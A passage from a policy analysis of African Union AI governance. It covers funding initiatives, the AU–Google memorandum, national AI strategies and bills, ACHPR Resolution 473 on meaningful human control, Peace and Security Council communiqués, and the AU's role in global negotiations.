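| Sources of money | Public, private and philanthropic | Not specified |
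| Publicly confirmed money | None | None |

The AU fund is more likely to become a real institution, because a named body has to set it up. It will probably be much smaller than $60 billion.

Both would compete for donors with other schemes. In February 2026 the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which aims to mobilise $1 billion a year for ten years. *African Development Bank and UNDP Advance Ai 10 Billion Initiative* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that a UNDP delegation visited the bank in October to move the initiative "from launch to delivery". The bank already finances projects across the continent, so this initiative may well be the first to spend money. *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in November the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed another fund,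 of $10 billion, to anchor a wider $50 billion plan. Adding these figures together would be a mistake because they are targets and proposals, and many of them would depend on the same lenders, companies and foundations.

### The AU's own steps in 2026

At their summit on 14–15 February 2026, the AU's heads of state and government named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, the AU's champion for AI and digital health. An AU champion promotes a subject among other leaders, but the title carries no budget or authority over them. Ethiopia was an understandable choice because it has a national AI institute, co-organised the 2025 dialogue, and has drafted an AI law. However, it had neither signed nor ratified the Malabo Convention by July 2024, so Abiy could usefully start by getting his own government to join.

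The same summit chose the AU's theme for 2027, which combines the single African air transport market with "new technologies for continental integration". The title does not mention AI, and aviation could easily take up much of the year. Still, the Commission could use the theme to raise AI with heads of state the same year it is supposed to review the strategy.

Two days after the summit, the AU Commission signed a memorandum of understanding with Google. It covers AI and cloud infrastructure, skills, research, start-ups, and "policy, governance, and responsible AI frameworks". Google also announced an AI training programme for African public officials, a target of training 3 million students and teachers by 2030, and free access to its Gemini Pro and NotebookLM tools. The African Union (2026) presented the agreement as a way to build "sovereign digital capacity" but gave no funding figure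 and no details of either side's obligations.

Free tools and training could soon help officials and students, especially now that the tools work in languages such as Amharic. They seem less likely to build sovereignty, because Google keeps control of Gemini and the servers and can change the price. The policy part of the memorandum raises a different problem, because Google would help shape rules that apply to its own products.

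### What governments have done

The annex to the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) counted six stand-alone national AI strategies. By June 2026 more than a dozen African states had adopted national AI policies "of some sort or another", according to the technology law scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026). That category is broader than the AU's, so the two figures do not show that the number of strategies has doubled. Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria now have national AI strategies of their own, which brings the stricter count to at least nine. Gabon may be next. *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that officials and development partners reviewed the country's draft in November 2026.

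Some national plans set numerical targets, which the continental strategy lacks. Williams (2026) reports in *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans* that Kenya's strategy and roadmap set a target of more than 100,000 kilometres of optical fibre by 2027. Egypt's second strategy, from January 2025, sets a target of 30,000 AI professionals. It is hard to know how much of this activity the AU caused, because Mauritius published its strategy in 2018 and Egypt its first in 2021, long before the AU had a policy to follow.

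Legislation is at an earlier stage. By June 2026, Kenya and Ethiopia had draft AI laws, and Morocco, Egypt and Nigeria were considering legislation. Kenya's bill would create an AI Commissioner and an advisory committee to regulate AI systems. The Commissioner could give people somewhere to complain, which no AU text can do by itself.

The regional economic communities have also begun work. By mid-November 2026, East African Community ministers had received a draft regional AI strategy (Whitehead, *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*, 2026). They had already approved an introductory AI module for university students in all subjects, but only asked member states to consider adding it to degree programmes (The Observer, *EAC ministers approve AI module for university students*, 2026). In July, COMESA, a trade bloc of 21 states in eastern and southern Africa, opened consultations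 on national AI strategies, beginning with Kenya and Zambia (Whitehead, *COMESA Launches National AI Strategy Consultations Across 21 Member States*, 2026). It is also drafting AI frameworks for its members (Waitathu, *Comesa member states moot harmonised AI framework*).

Kenya belongs to both communities and already has its own strategy. If the regional texts differ, its officials will have to reconcile them with each other and with the AU's. Regional rules would be more useful on matters that one state cannot settle alone, such as whether a medical AI system approved in Kenya also needs approval in Uganda.

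South Africa shows how national policymaking can fail even where capacity is relatively high. It led the continent in the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI, with 27.61 points out of 100. Yet the government had to withdraw its draft National AI Policy after problems with the sources it cited. "We didn't interrogate the bibliography," the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, admitted (Whitehead, 2026). The new draft has slipped to March 2027, after the end of Phase I. Someone could have caught the problem by looking up the references before publication. The AU offers governments help with writing strategies, and reviewing their drafts may be among the cheapest forms of help it could give.

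### Money, borrowed rules and foreign partners

A fair criticism of the Continental AI Strategy is that it has no budget and no way to make governments comply. *An In-Depth Analysis of the AU -AI Continental Strategy*, from CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, warned that each country would enforce different priorities according to its own needs.

The AU's best defence of the strategy's lack of enforcement is that its binding texts have done no better. The Malabo Convention took nine years to enter into force, and the Digital Trade Protocol is still not in force. Governments can adopt a non-binding strategy at once and adapt it to their own laws, and several have written national strategies since 2024.

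A ministry can copy a policy almost for free, but building a data centre takes money and reliable electricity. About 600 million Africans lack reliable electricity, according to News Ghana. Even cheaper steps have stalled. Yilma and Mutung'u found some countries had not set up or funded the institutions their own AI strategies called for. Lack of money therefore seems a more serious weakness than lack of sanctions.

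Yilma and Mutung'u also object to borrowing from Europe. The Kenyan and Ethiopian bills adopt the risk-based approach of the EU's AI Act, which the two scholars argue suits countries with well-resourced regulators and people who know their rights. Many African states also copied European data protection law, then left the supervisory authority without resources or never created it. The EU's AI Act and data protection law add to the pressure to follow Europe because they can apply to companies outside it. *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa*, by Okolo, Abiero and Musoni, examined this influence alongside the rivalry between the United States and China.

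African governments have reasonable grounds for borrowing from the EU AI Act. An African company that sells AI services in the EU already has to meet EU rules, and a similar law at home could spare it a second set of requirements. Sorting systems by risk can also help a small regulator concentrate on those that decide who gets a loan or a welfare payment, rather than on spam filters. Yilma and Mutung'u do not consider the EU's approach inherently problematic. Their criticism applies more to the national bills than to the AU strategy, which does not copy the Act. A government that copies the Act's categories should still ask which of the Act's duties a small regulator could enforce.

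The criticism about dependence is harder to answer. The strategy wants AI development to rely mainly on African money, but UNESCO helped pay for the drafting. The Gates Foundation supported the launch of the Kigali declaration and sits on the Africa AI Council with Google and Microsoft. CIPIT argued that such partnerships are unequal and that foreign support can end up defining the African agenda. At a summit in Nairobi in May 2026, African leaders adopted a "third path" for AI that is meant to reduce dependence on concentrated technological power, according to People Daily's *Forward Summit declaration* (2026).

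Defenders can reply that refusing foreign help would leave most countries with less capability. A university without powerful computers cannot use them to train the researchers who might later build African systems. "Local First" also does not rule out partnerships. CIPIT welcomed the principle but thought it needed specific guidelines for each stage of an AI system's life.

This reply is convincing for scholarships, computing time and open datasets, whose benefits last after the partner leaves. It is much weaker for free access to a company's own tools, and weaker still when the company helps write policy. The AU could reduce the risk by requiring, before it signs, that public bodies can take their data elsewhere, that training also covers competing and open models, and that companies may comment on draft rules but not write them.

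## Human rights, security and global negotiations, 2021–2026

The AU's human rights and security bodies have worked on AI separately from the Continental AI Strategy, and the human rights body started first. Both want "meaningful human control" over AI systems, but neither can make that binding by itself. By April 2026, the AU had not finished the common position on AI and security that its Peace and Security Council had requested almost two years earlier.

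### Resolution 473 and human control

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (ACHPR), which is separate from the AU Commission, monitors whether governments respect the African Charter, a binding human rights treaty. Its resolutions are not binding, but they can guide how governments and courts read the Charter.

In February 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (ACHPR) adopted Resolution 473, the *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (2021). It states that all AI with "far reaching consequences for humans" must remain under meaningful human control, and that this norm "should be codified as a human rights principle". The idea came from debates about weapons. In its 2015 guidance on the right to life, the Commission had written that humans should keep such control over any machine that selects human targets or uses force. Resolution 473 extended the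 principle to civilian systems.

The extension could help someone who applies for welfare payments. The Malabo Convention's rule on automated decisions probably stops applying once an official is involved. Resolution 473 is stricter, since an official who approves hundreds of recommendations a day without checking them hardly has meaningful control. But the African Commission did not define "meaningful control". A usable definition would have to cover how much time and information the official needs, and whether she can overrule the software without getting into trouble with her manager.

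The resolution also asked governments to make AI decisions easy to understand for the people they affect, which goes further than the Malabo Convention. A bank that scores loan applications with a large neural network could struggle to comply, because even the developers of such systems often cannot explain a particular output in simple terms. The resolution asked governments to adapt imported AI to African needs, and the AU to develop a regional regulatory framework.

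The African Commission can press governments on these issues when it reviews their regular reports under the Charter, but only seven of 54 states were up to date with their reports in May 2026, according to the Commission's *Final Communiqué of the 87th Ordinary Session* (2026). Eighteen had more than three reports overdue, and six had never submitted one.

### The study and what followed

Resolution 473 also committed the African Commission to a study of AI and human rights. Future Media News' *African Commission on Human and People's Rights (ACHPR) Focal Point* (2024) announced a consultation in Kigali that September on a draft of the study. The Commission published the draft for comment on 8 April 2025, according to ICNL (2025). ICNL, a non-profit legal organisation, responded jointly with CIPESA and other African groups.

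The ACHPR's draft *Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence* (2025) goes through the Charter right by right, from fair trial and the vote to health and work. It identifies benefits of AI for diagnosis, farming and voter registration, and warns of mass surveillance, biased policing and job losses. The Charter also protects the rights of whole peoples, including the right to development, which the draft covers in a separate part. These collective rights allow the African Commission to consider harms that data protection law tends to miss. For example, a foreign company might train a speech system on recordings in an African language with every speaker's consent, yet the community as a whole could get nothing from the product.

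The draft recommends building up rules in stages. The African Commission would start with two declarations, one on civilian AI and one on military AI. It would then write a model law for national parliaments to adapt, and the AU would eventually negotiate a framework convention on AI and human rights. A framework convention sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements, as the UN climate convention did with the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. The draft also proposes a working group and a special rapporteur on AI.

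This order makes sense because only the convention would have to go through the AU's slow ratification process. Model laws have a better record. The African Commission issued one on access to information in 2013, and 29 African states had laws on the subject by July 2025, according to ACHPR's *Resolution on the need to undertake a study on the review* (2025). Some of those laws, such as South Africa's, are older than the model, so not all of them can be attributed to it.

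The Pan-African Parliament could help here, although it is a consultative body that can debate and recommend but cannot pass laws that bind AU members. The draft study gives it only a general role, to deal with AI within its existing mandate. Its membership is probably its most useful feature, because national parliaments choose its members from their own ranks. A member from Zambia who has debated a model AI law can take it home and introduce it as a bill, though Zambia's parliament would decide whether to pass it.

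The study is late. Its lead commissioner, the Ethiopian legal scholar Solomon Dersso, reported in May in *Working Group on Extractive Industries, Environment and Human Rights Violations* (2026) that he was finishing the last revision and that the African Commission would consider adopting it in July. ACHPR's *Final Communiqué* (2026) does not include the study among the documents adopted that month. The African Commission's next session ended in Dakar on 21 October, according to APAnews' *African Human Rights Commission Session ends in Dakar* (2026), and it is unclear whether the members took up the study there.

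Adoption could lead to further steps fairly quickly. At its session in April and May 2026, the African Commission adopted another study led by Dersso, on climate change, and resolved to turn it into guidelines.

Meanwhile, the African Commission has moved faster on data and online platforms. Resolution 620, from November 2024, responded to "data exploitation practices" by large technology companies. It asked states to ensure that data held by big entities is "publicly available by default", according to Arends's *Give us our data back, says AU* (2024). Arends expected this to help users get their own data from companies such as TikTok. But giving a user her own records is different from publishing them, and the Commission's guidelines will have to separate the two. The Commission asked for comments on a draft in April 2026, according to Media Rights Agenda's *African Commission Calls for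 Public Input into Draft Instrument on Access* (2026).

In March 2025 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (ACHPR) decided to write guidelines on public interest content for all platforms operating in Africa, in its *Resolution on working towards the assessment of public interest content* (2025). Commissioners reviewed a draft in July 2026, along with separate draft guidelines on the responsibilities of technology companies.

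### The Peace and Security Council, 2024–2026

The AU Peace and Security Council held its first meeting on AI, its 1214th meeting overall, on 13 June 2024, a month before the Executive Council endorsed the Continental AI Strategy. It asked the AU Commission to study AI's effects on peace, security, democracy and development. It also called for an advisory group that would propose options for governing AI, including military AI, and report every six months. Finally, it requested two Common African Positions, agreed lines for African states to take into international negotiations. One would cover the same subjects as the study, and the other would explain how international humanitarian law applies to AI in war. The Peace and Security Council had adopted a similar common position, on international law in cyberspace, in January 2024.

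Ministers returned to AI at the AU Peace and Security Council's 1267th meeting on 20 March 2025 and its 1339th on 16 April 2026. By the second meeting, the advisory group existed and had made progress on a policy brief, but the AU Commission had finished neither the study nor the broader common position. The Council told the Commission to "expedite" both and asked for "periodic" reports, where it had previously specified one every six months. Its communiqué does not mention the common position on humanitarian law, which is arguably more urgent than the broader one because armed groups in Africa already use drones.

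In its April 2026 communiqué, the Council also called for AI rules, or possibly a charter, aligned with humanitarian law and "principles of meaningful human control". This gives the African Commission's idea the support of a more powerful political body. But the Council did not define human control either, and it did not call it a human right.

The Council's own plans show why a definition would help. It wants AI to analyse data and make predictions for the Continental Early Warning System, which looks for signs of coming conflict. If the software wrongly predicts an attack, someone must be able to check the warning against reports from the area before governments move troops. A rule written only for weapons would not cover this use of AI.

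### From optimism to realism?

Dersso and Habu (2026) argue in *From Optimism to AI Realism* that the Council has changed its view of AI. They write for Amani Africa, an Addis Ababa research organisation that follows the Council closely. In their reading, the Council expected at its June 2024 meeting that AI would promote peace and development almost automatically, while at its April 2026 meeting it kept that ambition but paid more attention to the risks and to Africa's weak position.

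The Council's position changed, but less than the title suggests. In 2024 the Council had already asked for safeguards on military AI, data protection and AI-generated disinformation, and in 2026 it still wanted to put AI into its own early warning system. The clearer shift was towards sovereignty, from wanting equal access to AI products in 2024 to wanting Africa to control its own AI technology across "the entire AI ecosystem" by 2026.

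Dersso and Habu identify several subjects that the Council should examine more closely:

- autonomous weapons, drone warfare and targeting by algorithm;
- the electricity and water that data centres use;
- the effect of automation on jobs, especially for young people;
- biometric surveillance, facial recognition and other tools of digital repression.

The gap on weapons is the hardest to excuse. The communiqué expresses concern about the "potential weaponization of AI", but the problem is already more than potential. *Strategic paradox* (Turobov, 2025) quotes AU texts from 2024 that describe autonomous weapons in Libya's conflict and drones that Al-Shabaab, the Somali armed group, used to watch AU troops. The paper also found that the AU had called for a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons, a call the Council did not repeat in April 2026.

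The surveillance gap is politically harder to close because the governments on the Council buy these systems themselves. Dersso and Habu want a comprehensive human rights framework to address it. Dersso has a stake in this, since he leads the African Commission's study and would presumably like the Council to use it. The recommendation still addresses a real omission, especially since the Continental AI Strategy's drafters dropped their own proposal on surveillance.

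### Data localisation and source code

In April 2026 the Council called for industrial policies that support data localisation, technology transfer and "disclosure of source code to ensure digital catchup". This conflicts with the AU's own trade policy, because the Digital Trade Protocol restricts both localisation and forced disclosure, with exceptions for public policy and security. The Council's communiqué does not mention the Protocol.

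No government faces a legal conflict yet, because the communiqué is not binding and the Protocol is not in force. Once the Protocol applies, its parties would have to follow it where the two conflict. The exceptions would then allow some of what the Council wants, depending mainly on a government's reasons.

Suppose Nigeria required a Kenyan payments company to keep its Nigerian customers' records in Lagos. Nigeria might defend the rule on security grounds if its investigators could not get records quickly from Nairobi. But it would have to show that a milder measure, such as guaranteed remote access, would not work. If Nigeria's aim was to bring business to data centres in Lagos, the rule would look like a disguised trade barrier, which the Protocol forbids.

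The exceptions for source code do not serve the Council's purpose. A regulator who obtains code under them must keep it secure, so local programmers could not see it or use it to catch up. Governments that want shared code would do better to fund open-source software, whose developers publish the code voluntarily.

The most promising compromise on data is localisation within Africa as a whole. The Protocol's ban on server requirements covers businesses from other State Parties, so requiring an American cloud company to keep certain data somewhere in Africa would not obviously breach it. The parties would need to settle whether the company's African subsidiaries, which might claim the same protection as African firms, are covered. Africa also has few large data centres, and a start-up that has to use them could pay more than its foreign competitors.

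### The AU in global negotiations

The AU has several ways to influence global rules on AI. Its members hold 54 of the 193 seats in the UN General Assembly. It has been a permanent member of the G20, the group of large economies, since 2023, and South Africa held the G20 presidency in 2025. It can also draw on the African Digital Compact of June 2024.

The AU's Peace and Security Council called for a Global Compact on AI ahead of the UN's Summit of the Future. In September 2024 the summit adopted a Global Digital Compact, which covers AI among other subjects. It committed UN members to a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The AU got part of what it wanted, but its influence is hard to measure because a UN advisory body and many other governments had supported similar ideas.

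The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was meant to give countries with less AI capacity more influence over the debate. Less than three months earlier, the Council was still asking for the Common African Position to be finished, so the AU had little time to agree on a shared position.

Some of the most concrete African proposals came from outside the AU. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research centre, used its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* to ask for red lines grounded in human rights, ideally in a global convention, and for a fund to pay for computing power in poorer countries. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (ACHPR) had sent the UN its views on military AI in 2025, stressing the need for African perspectives in global AI governance.

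In *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, Spiniello (2026) asks how the AU can shape norms while others control the infrastructure. She starts from the legal scholar Anu Bradford's account of three "digital empires": the United States with its companies, China with its state-led industry, and the EU with its regulation. Spiniello objects that this account reduces other countries to recipients of rules and technology. She sees the Continental AI Strategy, read together with the AU's older texts on data and expression, as a way for African states to agree on priorities before the final stages of international negotiations.

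Human control over weapons is a good test of her argument. The African Commission adopted the principle in 2015. In 2018 the African Group told UN experts on autonomous weapons that giving up control to machines was "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant, and against public conscience". The Council supported the principle again in 2026. African states did not need to build any weapons to take this position, and they have held it for more than a decade. But they did not invent the idea, and their support is one of many reasons it has spread.

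Her argument works less well for commercial AI. Tech Policy Press' *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices* argues the opposite, that influence over rules tends to follow market size and control of infrastructure. The EU can make foreign companies change their products because those companies want to sell to Europeans. The AU will have no comparable single market until the Digital Trade Protocol takes effect, and even then that market would be smaller for most AI companies.

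A report by The Lawyers Hub, a Nairobi policy organisation, and the French development agency also found that Africa's regulatory capacity had grown but that the continent still had little influence over global rules. According to iAfrica (2026), the report proposed a regulatory dialogue between the AU and the EU and a $200 million fund for African capacity in AI governance. At their summit in November 2025, the two unions had already reaffirmed a commitment to "human-centric, trustworthy AI" (Musoni and Mabika, *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*), though the phrase is too broad to commit either side to much.

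Spiniello is therefore right that the AU can influence norms without owning the technology, at least where votes and shared principles matter more than sales. But that influence depends on African states agreeing early, and the AU has been slow to reach agreement on AI.

### Do AU bodies duplicate one another?

Turobov, writing for the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge, provides the most systematic evidence on duplication. He examined 99 AU policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024. Apart from the Continental AI Strategy and a few directives, most were broader digital policies or communiqués. He found non-binding mandates, overlapping drafts and fragmented coordination.

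He does not explain in the article how he chose the documents or measured overlap, so the finding is better read as a general description than as a count. The figure of 99 can also mislead, because a communiqué that mentions AI in one paragraph is not a competing AI policy.

Later events still support Turobov. He notes that the AU proposed a Pan-African charter on ethical AI in 2018. Eight years later, the Council again raised the possibility of a charter, while the African Commission's draft study proposed a convention. At the April 2026 meeting, Algeria's minister for start-ups, Noureddine Ouadah, called for an integrated continental framework for AI governance, according to APS's *Algeria calls for continent-wide AI governance framework* (2026). The AU had already endorsed a strategy with a chapter on governance less than two years earlier.

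Repetition like this takes up the time of a small number of officials and experts. It also leaves governments unsure which text to follow. A justice ministry that wants to regulate facial recognition could consult the strategy, AUDA-NEPAD's roadmap and Resolution 473, and may soon also have a common position and a model law to consider.

There is still a good case for having several bodies. Under the draft study, the African Commission would set human rights standards, the Peace and Security Council would handle security, and regional communities would adapt rules to local conditions. An independent human rights body can also take up subjects that governments would rather avoid. If the Executive Council's strategy were the AU's only text on AI, surveillance would get much less attention.

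The bodies can work together when instructed to. In February 2024 the Executive Council asked the AU Commission to update the model law on access to information jointly with the African Commission. The Peace and Security Council and the African Commission also held a consultation in August 2026 and promised closer cooperation, according to the AU Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué of the 1362nd Meeting of the PSC* (2026). Both bodies support a single definition of meaningful human control but neither has written one, so drafting it together would be a sensible place to start.
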